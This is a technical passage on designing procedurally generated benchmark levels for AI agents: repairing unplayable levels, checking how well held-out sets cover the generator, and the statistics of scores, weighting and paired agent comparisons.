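The solver has one yes-or-no variable for each type of object in each cell, and exactly one type must be present in every cell. The level must also have one player, one key and one door. To make sure that the player can reach the key and the door, the solver treats the map as a network of pipes. The player's cell supplies water, and the key and the door each use one unit. With $f(u,v)$ for the flow from cell $u$ to its neighbour $v$, $s_v$ for the supply at $v$ and $t_v$ for the amount used there, every cell must satisfy

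$$s_v + \sum_u f(u,v) = t_v + \sum_u f(v,u).$$

No water can flow out of a wall or a door. If walls surround the key, no water can reach it, and the equations have no solution until the solver changes the map. Among all the maps that satisfy the equations, it chooses the one with the lowest cost

$$\sum_o (10\,d_o + m_o),$$

where $d_o$ is the number of objects of type $o$ that it deletes and $m_o$ is the total number of cells by which it moves the others. Moving an object one cell costs a tenth as much as deleting it. A simpler rule would be to change as few tiles as possible, but in one of the study's examples that rule turns an enemy into a wall. With the weighted costs, the enemy and a neighbouring wall swap places, and the level keeps all its enemies.

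A cheap repair can create a new problem. In level B of the earlier corridor example, the key was behind the door that it opens. The cheapest repair swaps the two, at a cost of 2:

```
Before         After
#########      #########
#..S.DKG#      #..S.KDG#
#########      #########
```

The player can now win by walking right four times, picking up the key on the way. This makes the level degenerate, because it no longer tests whether the agent knows to fetch a key.

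Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this. In human-made levels, the shortest path from the key to the door averages 12.5 steps, compared with 8.6 in the repaired levels. The repairs may not be the only cause, since the network itself may place keys too close to doors. When the researchers included a simplified repair step in the network's training, the average rose to 10.1.

By other measures, repair did less damage than rejection. Only 243 of the network's 1,000 levels were playable, and 129 of those were distinct. Repair made all 1,000 playable, 851 of them distinct, and took an average of 0.13 seconds per level. The researchers also compared the 243 playable levels and 243 repaired ones with the human-made levels by how often each two-by-two pattern of tiles occurred. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.272 for the playable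 levels and 0.108 for the repaired ones. Keeping only playable levels restricts the set to the part of the distribution where the network makes few mistakes, while repair uses all of it. But two-by-two patterns don't capture how far a key is from its door, so this measure wouldn't detect the fault in the corridor.

Repair can also turn different levels into the same one. Based on the study's percentages, repair created about 34 of the 149 duplicates. In one case, two levels had gaps in different parts of the outer wall, and filling the gaps made them identical. Any added constraint carries this risk. *Representing and Generating Levels Over Time through Playtrace Reconstructive Partitioning* (2026) notes that even requiring a ring of walls around a level drastically reduces the number of levels a generator can make.

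Repairing a level can take longer than generating a new one, as Bazzaz and Cooper (2024) point out in *Guided Game Level Repair via Explainable AI*. Their solver must create a path to the goal and incurs a penalty for each original tile it changes. To speed it up, they train a neural network to tell solvable levels from unsolvable ones, identify the region that most influenced its classification, and set the penalty for changes there to a tenth of the penalty elsewhere. If generating a replacement is quick, repair is worthwhile mainly for levels with rare factor values that the designer doesn't want to lose.

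A repaired level is only as sound as the rules given to the solver. Zhang and colleagues note that games with complicated jumping physics need approximations, and that a level can satisfy all the constraints and still be too hard to play. The repaired level may also be one the generator could never have made. The original seed no longer reproduces it, so the designer has to store either the finished map or the seed and every change.

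### What to publish

Readers can judge these decisions only if they can see which levels the designers rejected. Without Avalon's published list of problem levels, nobody outside the project could have noticed that "find" had lost three of its hardest levels. The list would be more useful if it also gave the number of attempts at each level and the seed of each replacement.

A single rejection rate for the whole generator would hide this kind of loss. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* breaks down the share of solvable problems by the number of task steps, rooms and objects. With such figures, a reader can undo the effect of redrawing on the mixture by dividing each factor value's share by its pass rate and rescaling the results to sum to 100%. In the example with open and dense levels, 62.5/1 and 37.5/0.6 both equal 62.5, which restores the even split. This corrects the proportions but can't show how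 an agent would have done on solvable levels that the designers rejected by mistake.

Readers need the seeds of the rejected levels and the reason for each rejection. A level marked "unsolved after eight attempts" may be worth trying again, but one marked "proved impossible by exhaustive search" is not, as long as the solver's rules are right.

Finally, the set needs a version number that changes whenever a level does, and every published score should include it. Replacing three of the 50 "find" levels can change an agent's success rate on the task by up to six percentage points, even if the agent is the same. The generator's code needs a version number too, because fixing a bug may change the levels it makes from some seeds, including levels that had nothing wrong with them. A list of seeds therefore identifies the levels only together with the code that produced them.

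## Checking that the held-out set covers the generator

Designers can check in three ways whether a held-out set represents its generator. They can check that every factor value appears in the set, such as every type of predator. They can also check for combinations of values, such as each predator on each kind of terrain. Finally, they can compare proportions, so that a predator found in a tenth of the generator's levels doesn't turn up in half of the set. A set may contain every value but lack most of the combinations, or contain every combination in the wrong proportions.

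### Values that chance leaves out

If a factor value occurs in each level with probability $p$, it is missing from $n$ random levels with probability

$$P(\text{missing}) = (1-p)^n.$$

Avalon's set has 50 levels for each task. In a set of that size, a value that the generator picks with 5% probability is missing 8% of the time, and one that it picks with 2% probability is missing 36% of the time. The designers would need 149 levels to reduce the 36% to 5%.

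When a factor has many values, a held-out set is more likely to miss at least one of them. If a generator picks one of 20 enemy types with equal probability for each level, any particular type has an 8% chance of being missing from 50 random levels, but there is an 84% chance that at least one type will be missing.

Leaving a rare value out of the held-out set hardly changes the average score. If the value appears in a fraction $p$ of generated levels, and an agent's success rate is $J_v$ on those levels and $J_{\text{rest}}$ on all others, the omission changes the expected score by $p\,(J_{\text{rest}} - J_v)$. For a value that appears in 2% of levels, this is at most two percentage points. But the set then contains no evidence about that value, which matters if the designers want to claim that an agent can eat every kind of food or escape from every kind of predator.

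### Avalon's forced levels

Before generating the rest of Avalon's held-out set, Albrecht and colleagues made one level for each type of food in the "eat" task, each type of prey in "hunt" and each type of predator in "avoid", so that every type would appear. They gave these levels a difficulty of 0.5 in "eat" and 1 in the other two tasks. They then added levels until each task had 50, using the same procedure as for all 20 tasks, which sets 20% of the levels to difficulty 1 and spaces the others evenly between 0 and 1.

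Even spacing ensures that the held-out set covers the range of difficulties, just as forced levels ensure that it covers the types of animal. Forty evenly spaced levels leave gaps of about 0.025 between neighbouring difficulties. If the researchers had drawn 40 difficulties at random, the largest untested gap would have been about 0.1 on average, or a tenth of the scale.

Albrecht and colleagues write that they ensured the levels "fully represented their underlying task generators", and give the types of food in "eat" as their example. The claim is justified for the presence of food, prey and predators in these three tasks. In other tasks, which types are present still depends on chance. "Throw" has several types of prey, "fight" several types of predator, and "open" several types of doors and locks, but none of these tasks has forced levels.

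The claim is weaker for combinations. In "avoid", every forced level has difficulty 1, so the set is guaranteed to test an agent against each predator only at the hardest setting. A particular predator will appear at difficulty 0.3 only by chance. Some of the forced levels may also be unusual for the generator, because it makes aggressive predators more likely as difficulty rises and so would seldom produce a mild predator at difficulty 1 without being forced to.

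The proportions also don't follow from the generator. With 20% of levels at the maximum and the rest evenly spread, the average difficulty is 0.6, compared with 0.5 if all were evenly spread. The average may be higher in "hunt" and "avoid". Avalon has 17 types of animal, so these two tasks should have about 17 forced levels between them, all at difficulty 1. It is unclear from the paper whether these count towards the 20%. If they don't, a task with nine forced levels would have about 17 of its 50 levels, or a third, at maximum difficulty.

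A designer may have good reasons to include more hard levels than an even spread would, but a reader who wants a different average then has to reweight the levels.

Avalon's generator can vary the colours and models of trees, food and animals, as well as the size, shape and weight of objects. In the benchmark, Albrecht and colleagues turn most of this variation off and mainly vary the height and layout of the terrain. The held-out set can represent only this restricted version of the generator, so a good score doesn't show whether an agent would still recognise food of a different colour.

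### Combinations of values

Software testers have a similar problem when a program has too many settings to try every combination. In combinatorial testing, they choose a set of tests in which every pair of values appears at least once, on the assumption that most faults depend on only one or two settings. The same method works for levels. Suppose a generator has three factors with two values each, which makes eight possible combinations. Four levels are enough to include every pair:

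| Level | Terrain | Predator | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | flat | wolf | day |
| 2 | flat | bear | night |
| 3 | hilly | wolf | night |
| 4 | hilly | bear | day |

The table contains all 12 pairs of values, four for each choice of two factors. Two levels would be enough to include every value: a wolf on flat ground by day, and a bear on hilly ground at night. But those two levels contain only six of the 12 pairs. An agent that can't deal with wolves at night would complete both and fail level 3.

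The four levels still leave out half of the eight three-way combinations. An agent that fails only when it meets a bear on hilly ground at night would complete all four. To rule this out, the designers need full three-way coverage, which here means including all eight levels. In general, $t$-way coverage is the share of possible combinations of $t$ factor values that appear in the set.

In a realistic generator, a held-out set can contain every value of every factor but miss many combinations of values. Ten independent factors with four equally likely values each have 720 pairs, 7,680 three-way combinations and about a million combinations of all ten. Fifty random levels will almost certainly contain every individual value, but on average they will contain 96% of the pairs and only 55% of the three-way combinations. No set of 50 levels could contain every three-way combination, because any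 three factors have 64 combinations.

Before calculating such a percentage, designers have to divide any factor with continuous values, such as the width of a chasm, into ranges. Wide ranges make coverage look better than narrow ones. Designers also have to leave out combinations that the generator can't produce or that always make a level impossible. Otherwise, a coverage of 90% might mean that 10% of the combinations are missing by oversight, or that they don't exist.

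Pairwise coverage doesn't measure proportions, and designing a held-out set for it usually distorts them. A pair that occurs in one of every 10,000 generated levels must appear in the set, just like a pair that occurs in one of every four.

In *MANTRA*, a benchmark that tests whether language-model agents follow written procedures, Anand and colleagues design the generator to cover the procedure manual. It divides the manual into chapters, sections and paragraphs, and records which parts refer to each other. It then chooses one or more connected parts, favouring those it has used least often, and has a language model write a scenario about them. A scenario might use only the paragraph on checking the company's stock before buying hardware, or combine it with a second paragraph.

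This spreads the scenarios over the manual, but the count happens before validation, which more than half of the tasks failed. Filtering, like redrawing, can make some values rarer than others, so designers should measure coverage again on the levels that remain.

### Comparing proportions with a fresh sample

To check the proportions, designers can generate a large new sample, say 10,000 levels, and compare it with the held-out set. The new levels have to go through the same filters as the held-out ones. If the held-out set contains only solvable levels, for instance, designers should remove impossible levels from the new sample too.

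Factors that the generator sets directly can be compared by counting. But many important properties of a level result indirectly from the generator's choices, such as the length of the shortest route, which no parameter may specify. Smith and Whitehead (2010), in *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator*, introduced a method for studying such properties. They use "expressive range" to mean the range and variety of levels that a generator can make. To examine it, they generate many levels, measure at least two properties of each, and plot the results as a two-dimensional histogram. Peaks show what the generator makes often, and empty areas show what it makes rarely or never.

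They applied the method to Launchpad, their own generator for platform games, using 10,000 levels for each plot. Linearity measures how closely the platforms follow a straight line. The program fits a line through the platforms' midpoints and calculates their average distance from it. Leniency is based on how many ways the player can come to harm. Gaps and enemies count as 1, springs as 0.5, moving platforms as −0.5, and jumps without a gap as −1.

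The histogram showed that Launchpad mostly made levels close to a straight line, which Smith and Whitehead had not intended. They traced this to a small change late in development. To give levels a recognisable pattern, they had made each component slightly more likely to reappear once the program had used it. As a result, an upward jump was likely to follow another upward jump, and several in a row form a straight slope. They write that they would never have noticed the effect without this analysis.

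A benchmark designer can place the held-out levels on the same histogram. A set of 50 levels can't fill a fine grid, so the cells have to be large. If 30% of the fresh levels fall into one cell, about 15 of the 50 held-out levels should as well. Anything from 9 to 21 would be normal sampling variation, but a count of four would be a warning. An area that is empty even in the fresh sample may be impossible to fill because some measurements exclude each other, or the generator may reach it very rarely. The solver-based method of *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range* can help distinguish these cases, since it tries to build a level with specified measurements.

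The weakness of the method is the choice of measurements. Withington and Tokarchuk (2023), in *The Right Variety*, point out that a plot can show great variety in two properties while all the levels are alike in a third. They also find that researchers rarely justify their choices. Many reuse linearity and leniency from the original study but often calculate them differently. One later study, for example, calculates leniency as the number of rewards minus the number of enemies. Measures are hard to reuse well because those designed for one game may make no sense in another, and Withington and colleagues found that 47 of the 86 level generators in their survey used a game or level format created for the study.

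Withington and Tokarchuk propose criteria for choosing a pair of measurements. The two should not be strongly correlated, since a second measurement that follows the first adds little. Good levels should be spread evenly over the plot, so that an empty area isn't just one where no playable level can exist. And levels with similar values for the pair should differ as little as possible in the other available measurements. Withington and Tokarchuk used these criteria to rank more than 150 pairs for *Super Mario Bros.* levels. Such a ranking can find the best of the pairs considered, but it can't show whether an important property was left out.

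Another option is a corner plot, which shows all the pairs at once in a grid of small histograms. Summerville introduced it in *Expanding Expressive Range* (2018). The designer doesn't need to choose a pair, but each histogram still shows only two properties, so they could miss that no small map has both a long route and many enemies.

A difference in measurements may also be irrelevant. *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* (2023) warns that players don't necessarily perceive a difference that a program has calculated. For a benchmark, a difference matters if it changes what the agent has to do. A set with too many green walls will give the same scores as a balanced one if the agents ignore colour.

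### Tests that use many features at once

A two-sample test measures how much two collections of levels differ across any number of features. One widely used measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires a function $k(x,y)$ that gives the similarity of two levels, usually 1 if all their measured features are the same and close to 0 if they are very different. With $x$ and $x'$ for levels drawn from the held-out set and $y$ and $y'$ for levels drawn from the fresh sample,

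$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each collection, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If the two distributions are identical, the terms cancel to zero.

In the simplest case, $k$ is 1 if two levels have the same factor value and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum, over all values, of the squared difference between that value's shares in the two distributions. In the earlier example, redrawing impossible levels from the whole generator reduced the share of dense levels from 50% to 37.5% and raised the share of open levels by the same amount, so MMD² is $0.125^2 + 0.125^2 = 0.031$.

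To check whether such a value could be due to chance, the designers mix the two collections and pick levels at random to serve as the held-out set. They calculate MMD² for this random set and repeat the process, say, 1,000 times. If the real set's value is larger than 95% of the random ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. For random sets of 100 levels with an even split, MMD² averages about 0.005, so 0.031 would be unusually large.

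Passing the test is weaker evidence, particularly for a small set. Suppose 20% of a generator's levels are indoors, but only five of the 50 held-out levels are, half the expected number. About one random set in 20 would have five or fewer by chance, so a test would give little sign of a problem. The size of the difference is therefore more informative than the test result. A designer who knows that the set has half as many indoor levels as it should can correct this, whether or not the difference is statistically significant.

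The result also depends on the similarity function $k$. If $k$ compares 30 features and the set is unbalanced in only one, the other 29 can hide the difference. Testing each feature separately avoids this but causes false alarms, since 20 independent tests at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average even when the set is balanced. Neither approach can detect an imbalance in a feature that nobody measured.

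Withington and Tokarchuk mention a partial remedy from their earlier work, which is to have a neural network derive the features from the levels. Designers then don't have to think of every property in advance, but the features may reflect the colour of the walls more than the one missing tile that blocks the exit.

### Letting agents' results choose the features

Designers can use instance space analysis, a method from research on optimisation algorithms, to choose which level features to plot. They measure many features of each level, run several agents on every level, and keep the features that help to predict which agents succeed. They then combine these features into two coordinates so that levels with similar results lie close together. They can mark on this map where each agent does well, and compare the held-out set with a fresh sample from the generator. If the set has missed an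 area, they can generate more levels there.

Unlike a gap in an ordinary histogram, a gap on the map is likely to affect scores. If the set has no levels in an area where agent A usually beats agent B, it will underestimate A. But the map depends on the agents. The baseline agents scored zero on Avalon's "throw" task, so there would be no successes to predict from any feature. The analysis would leave out the distance to the prey, although that distance probably matters a great deal to any agent that has learned to throw.

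Designers can also use an agent for a simple check that doesn't require measuring any features. They run the agent on the held-out set and on a much larger fresh sample, then compare its success rates. If it succeeds on 70% of the held-out levels but 55% of the fresh ones, the set is too easy for this agent, even if nobody knows why. The check can detect differences in unmeasured features, provided they affect the agent. But errors can cancel out, for example if the set has too many easy mazes and too many hard fights. A new agent may also have trouble with a feature that made no difference to the old one.

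### Hand-designed, random or deliberately different

All these methods compare the held-out set with the generator, so they assume the set should represent the generator. Researchers in unsupervised environment design, the study of programs that choose an agent's training levels, usually take a different approach, training on generated levels and testing on a few designed by hand. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) object that hand-designed levels are arbitrary, so success on them doesn't represent performance in general. They also note that a few such levels can't test the field's central claim that its agents cope even with the worst solvable levels.

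They test on 10,000 random solvable levels instead, with ten episodes on each, and judge agents by their worst results (a measure called CVaR). A set this large should include most of the values the generator can produce. A value that occurs in one level out of 1,000 is almost certain to appear, usually about ten times. But the approach needs a fast simulator and rules out human comparison. At Avalon's rate of 13 minutes of play per level, human testing would take over 2,000 hours.

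Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge that hand-designed levels show how agents perform on tasks relevant to people. Random sampling can't replace them for this purpose, because a generator may almost never make the kind of structure a person would build. If a structure in a maze needs 20 particular cells to be right, and each is equally likely to be wall or floor, it appears in about one in a million random levels, so a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing it. This can matter in practice, as in Frogs, where some agents won most of their generated levels but none of the human-made ones.

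Hand-designed levels can fairly be called arbitrary, but a generator's distribution also depends on people's decisions, and sometimes on accidents such as Launchpad's preference for straight slopes. Random sampling lets the designers state exactly what the score estimates, though whether that is worth estimating depends on the generator. A benchmark can include both kinds of level if it reports their scores separately, since an average over 10,000 random levels and 12 hand-designed ones would barely reflect the hand-designed ones.

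The ARC Prize Foundation deliberately makes its private levels different from the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* has 25 public environments and two private sets of 55 each, one for testing commercial models and one for the competition. The private environments are harder and use a wider range of game mechanics, few of which appear in the public ones.

The foundation argues that secrecy no longer protects a test set if the public tasks come from the same distribution. A developer can have a model invent tasks like the public ones and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the correct ones. Millions of such tasks would cover the space so densely that the private tasks would contain little new. A perfectly representative held-out set would then measure how well the developer has covered the distribution, but the foundation wants to know how a model handles unfamiliar tasks.

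An experiment supports the foundation's concern. Researchers built harnesses, programs that guide a model's play, for three of the public environments. The foundation then tested the harnesses on the other public environments, which the researchers had not seen. One harness raised the score of Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one environment, but the score stayed at 0.0% on another environment. Results on a few known environments therefore did not reliably predict results on the others, even within the public set.

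A deliberately different test set has drawbacks. The private environments are also harder, so a model that does worse on them may have failed to generalise or may just have met more difficult games, and the usual generalisation gap can't distinguish between these explanations. Outsiders can't check the coverage of environments they aren't allowed to see. The foundation could publish how many private environments use each type of mechanic, but developers would then know what to train for.

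### Fitting a generator to an existing set

Sometimes the test levels come first and someone then writes a generator to make more of them. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) describes such a generator for the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver has to work out a rule that turns one coloured grid into another. People made the original examples by hand, usually three to five per puzzle, which is too few for some training methods and too few to expose a program that has merely stored the answers. Moffitt's generator supplied 100,000 more examples for a programming competition in which such programs were a risk.

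A new generator can be too narrow or too broad. One puzzle shows three pink rectangles on a 15-by-15 grid, some with a hole. The solver has to draw a green border around each rectangle and colour the holes yellow. A generator that made only solid rectangles would be too narrow, because a program could pass without handling holes. RE-ARC, an earlier generator for the same 400 puzzles, is deliberately broader than the original, varying the number of rectangles, their colours and the size of the grid.

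To guard against narrowness, Moffitt worked out by hand which parameters reproduce each original example, and the program checks that it can draw them all. He tested for excessive breadth by running existing solution programs on the new examples. These programs come from RE-ARC and from BARC, another generator, which covers 108 of the 400 puzzles. The table shows the share of puzzles on which the programs gave correct answers:

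| Source of the examples | BARC's programs | RE-ARC's programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BARC | 100% | 16.25% |
| RE-ARC | 3.7% | 100% |
| ARC-GEN | 100% | 100% |

BARC's programs handled RE-ARC's broader examples in only four of 108 puzzles (3.7%). RE-ARC's programs succeeded on 65 of the 108 puzzles that BARC covers (60%). Their overall rate is only 16.25%, mainly because BARC has no examples for most of the puzzles.

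The two checks complement each other, since a generator that is too narrow would also score 100% in the table. But the check against narrowness is incomplete, because when the program reproduces an original example, it receives the parameters directly and skips the step that normally chooses them at random. This proves that the program can draw the example, but not that the random step could produce those parameters. Checking the original parameters against the limits in the random step would test this directly. In the rectangle puzzle, whose code Moffitt prints, the random step appears able to produce all three originals.

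Neither check deals with proportions, and a handful of examples can't establish them. In the rectangle puzzle, the program discards any random layout whose holes cover fewer than six cells in total. The holes in the three original examples cover six, nine and 18 cells. The limit matches the smallest of these totals, but we can't tell from the examples whether the puzzle's designer would have accepted five.

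## How many levels to use and how to weight them

Even a representative way of choosing levels produces a different set each time, and some sets suit an agent better than others. The agent may also complete a level on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testing on more levels reduces the variation in score from both sources, but repeating the same levels reduces only the variation between attempts.

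### Variation between levels and between attempts

Suppose an agent makes $K$ attempts at each of $n$ levels, which the designers have drawn independently from the target distribution. With $s(c)$ for the agent's probability of completing level $c$, the variance of its mean score is

$$\text{Var}(\hat J) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK}, \qquad \sigma_b^2 = \text{Var}_c[s(c)], \quad \sigma_w^2 = \mathbb{E}_c[s(c)(1-s(c))].$$

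Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variation between levels, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variation between attempts at the same level. The standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true value, is the square root of the whole expression.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an example in which the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then $\sigma_b^2 = 1/12$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 1/6$. A second attempt at every level reduces the variance by a third, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. Twice as many levels would halve it, and there is no limit to the reduction from adding levels. For the same agent, the formula gives these standard errors for different ways of spending 1,000 attempts:

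| Levels | Attempts at each | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.016 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.043 |

If the total number of attempts $nK$ is fixed, only the first term of the formula changes, and it is smallest when every attempt is at a new level.

In the extreme case, an agent always solves half of the levels and never solves the rest. All attempts at a level then have the same result, so $\sigma_w^2 = 0$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 1/4$. The standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.07 with 50 levels and 0.016 with 1,000, however many attempts the agent makes at each. A researcher who ran 20 attempts at each of 50 levels and treated them as 1,000 independent results would report a standard error of 0.016, less than a quarter of the real one. Researchers should instead average the attempts at each level first and calculate the standard error from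 the $n$ averages.

A deterministic agent in a deterministic game either always passes a given level or always fails it, so removing the randomness from an agent doesn't make its score more reliable. In Miller's example, a language model that always gives its most likely answer, instead of choosing at random, has a success probability of 0 or 1 on every question. The variance between attempts disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

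Some real agents come close to the extreme case. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed 83 tasks in every run and solved 10 in every run, so only 35 had mixed results. With four runs per task, the variation between attempts gives a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. If the 128 tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, the formula gives about 3.0 points, and unlimited runs per task would reduce this only to 2.8. Spreading the same total number of runs over twice as many tasks would reduce it to 2.3.

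*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) finds a similar pattern on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Differences between questions account for about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times led to errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as adding new questions first did.

### When more attempts are worth making

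Repeated attempts make sense when new levels are expensive. If preparing a level costs $C_L$ and an attempt costs $C_A$, the number of attempts per level that gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget is

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{C_L}{C_A}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

In Miller's example, if a level costs 50 times as much as an attempt, the best choice is ten attempts per level. A designer who pays people to test every level, as Avalon's did, may well be in this position. If a program can generate and check levels almost for free, one attempt per level is best.

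Attempts are also all that matters if the score is meant to describe only the levels in the set. According to the news site Executive Gov, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on a broader population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the choice of levels adds no error. But most people who build a generator want to know how an agent does on levels outside the set.

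On a fixed set, a researcher can save attempts by concentrating them where the outcome is uncertain. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) proposes a pilot run on every task, followed by extra attempts at tasks whose pilot results suggest an uncertain outcome. The researcher still has to average within each task before averaging over tasks, or the uncertain tasks would count more because the agent attempted them more often.

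A single attempt per level cannot separate the two sources of variation. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a compromise of running every task once and repeating a random subset.

### Levels that are not independent draws

The formula assumes independent levels, but designers can get a smaller error by choosing levels with evenly spaced difficulties. Suppose an agent solves every level with a difficulty below 0.5 and none above it. On 50 random levels, its score has a standard error of 0.07 because the number of easy levels varies by chance. On 50 levels with evenly spaced difficulties, its score is always within 0.02 of the true value. Even spacing removes the variation due to difficulty and leaves only the variation between levels of the same difficulty.

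Related levels, such as small variations of the same map, have the opposite effect. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how strongly results within each group agree. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.62 percentage points, compared with 0.86 when treating all 2,500 questions as independent.

Adding levels also can't show whether a training method works reliably. Two training runs of the same method may produce agents of different ability, and a larger test set only measures each agent more precisely. Error bars for a claim about the method should therefore show the variation between training runs, as Cobbe and colleagues' do for Procgen, using three or four runs. Variation between levels is the right measure when the claim is about one particular agent.

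### Weighting levels to match the target

Designers often include more of some levels than the target distribution would. The plain mean then estimates success on the designers' mixture, with probabilities $q(c)$, instead of on the target $p(c)$. To correct this, they can give each level an importance weight, its probability under the target divided by its probability under the design:

$$w_i = \frac{p(c_i)}{q(c_i)}, \qquad \hat J_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

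With Avalon's mixture, suppose an agent's success rate is 0.5 over the 80% of levels with evenly spaced difficulties and 0.1 over the 20% at the maximum. The plain mean is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.42$. If the target is a uniform spread of difficulties, a difficulty of exactly 1 has probability zero, so the 20% at the maximum get a weight of 0 and the others a weight of $1/0.8 = 1.25$. The weighted mean is $0.8 \times 1.25 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, which is the correct value for that target.

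A uniform spread of difficulties is a reasonable target for Avalon. During training, Albrecht and colleagues draw difficulties uniformly between 0 and a maximum that rises as the agent succeeds, so an agent that reaches the top trains uniformly across the full range. Forced levels also need weights, because they make some types of food or animal more common than the generator would.

Weighting makes a score less precise if the success rate varies about equally within each group of levels. A set of 50 levels with unequal weights is then worth about as much as

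$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

equally weighted ones. In the Avalon example, this is 40. If outdoor levels make up 90% of the target but only half of the set, they get a weight of 1.8 and indoor levels get 0.2, which leaves the equivalent of about 30 levels. No weight can help if the set contains no indoor levels at all, because there is no result to multiply.

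The unweighted mean is correct if the designers' mixture of levels is the target. Designers who believe the hardest levels deserve a fifth of the score should report 0.42 and explain that choice. The unweighted mean is also enough for checking whether an agent has improved on a particular set. But weights can change which of two agents ranks higher, for example if one is better at maximum difficulty and the other is better everywhere else. Publishing each level's result and factor values lets readers apply their own weights.

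### Comparing two agents on the same levels

When two agents play the same levels, a set with too many hard levels lowers both scores, and much of this error cancels in the difference:

$$\text{Var}(\hat J_A - \hat J_B) = \text{Var}(\hat J_A) + \text{Var}(\hat J_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\hat J_A, \hat J_B).$$

The covariance is zero if the agents play separate random sets. On shared levels it is usually positive, because agents tend to find the same levels hard.

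Suppose agent A completes 32 of 50 levels, and agent B completes 24 of the same 50, all of which A also completes. If the agents had been tested on separate sets of 50 levels, the difference of 0.16 would have a standard error of 0.098 and could easily be due to chance. On shared levels, the standard error is 0.052. The agents' results differ on only eight levels, all completed by A and failed by B. If the agents were equally good, the chance that the same agent would do better on all eight would be $2 \times (1/2)^8$, or less than 1%.

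Miller also gives a formula for the number of levels a comparison needs. To detect a true difference $\delta$ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the designers need about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,v}{\delta^2}$$

levels, where $v$ is the variance of the difference between the agents' results on a single level. For a difference of three percentage points, Miller arrives at 969 questions. That calculation uses $v = 1/9$, but its assumptions (evenly spread success probabilities, a correlation of 0.5 and no variation between attempts) give $1/12 + 1/12 - 2/24 = 1/12$, so 727 questions would be enough. With one random attempt per question, $v$ rises to 5/12 and the number to about 3,600. Under the same assumptions, a task with 50 levels can reliably detect only a difference of 26 points with one attempt per level, or 14 points with ten.

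Repeated attempts help more in a paired comparison than in a single score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that when language models answer the same questions, the variation between attempts is typically larger than the variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two typical models has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing or repeated attempts. Using either one reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang attributes the pattern to the similarity of current language models, so it may not hold for very different agents. Even when it does, one attempt at each of 500 levels is more informative than ten attempts at each of 50. Repeats are valuable mainly because no levels can be added to the set.

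Pairing can also isolate the effect of a factor. The benchmark *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık et al., 2026) tests whether language models can reason from rules with exceptions, where new evidence may overturn a conclusion. A program generates the problems, and a logic engine checks them. Each problem uses one of two principles, last-link or weakest-link, to decide which of two conflicting arguments is stronger. Many models do better on last-link problems, but the two groups contain different problems, so the principle may not be the only cause.

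Deveci and colleagues therefore gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, the same problems under both principles. Changing 60 weakest-link problems to last-link raised its success rate from 16.7% to 26.7%, a gain of 10 points (95% interval 1.7 to 20.0). Changing 60 last-link problems to weakest-link lowered it from 23.3% to 20.0%, but the interval ran from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 10, so this change could be due to chance.

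### Fixed or fresh levels

Researchers can make paired comparisons between agents tested years apart if the test set is fixed and somebody has published the result on every level. If each test uses fresh levels, they have to run the older agent again, which may no longer be possible.

A fixed set of levels becomes less trustworthy with use. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of an agent on the same 50 levels and keeps the best. If every version has a true success rate of 50% and their luck is independent, the winner's score will be about 13 points too high on average. With 1,000 levels, the excess is about 3 points. Versions tested on the same levels share some of their luck, which makes the excess smaller. Using a new set for the final test removes it.

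Published material can also reveal the levels in a fixed set, so Albrecht and colleagues recommend testing agents trained on Avalon's human recordings on newly generated levels. Nobody has played these new levels, so they have no human results and a few may be impossible. A researcher could still divide an agent's score by the human average for the same task in the original set, if the new levels have the same mixture of difficulties.

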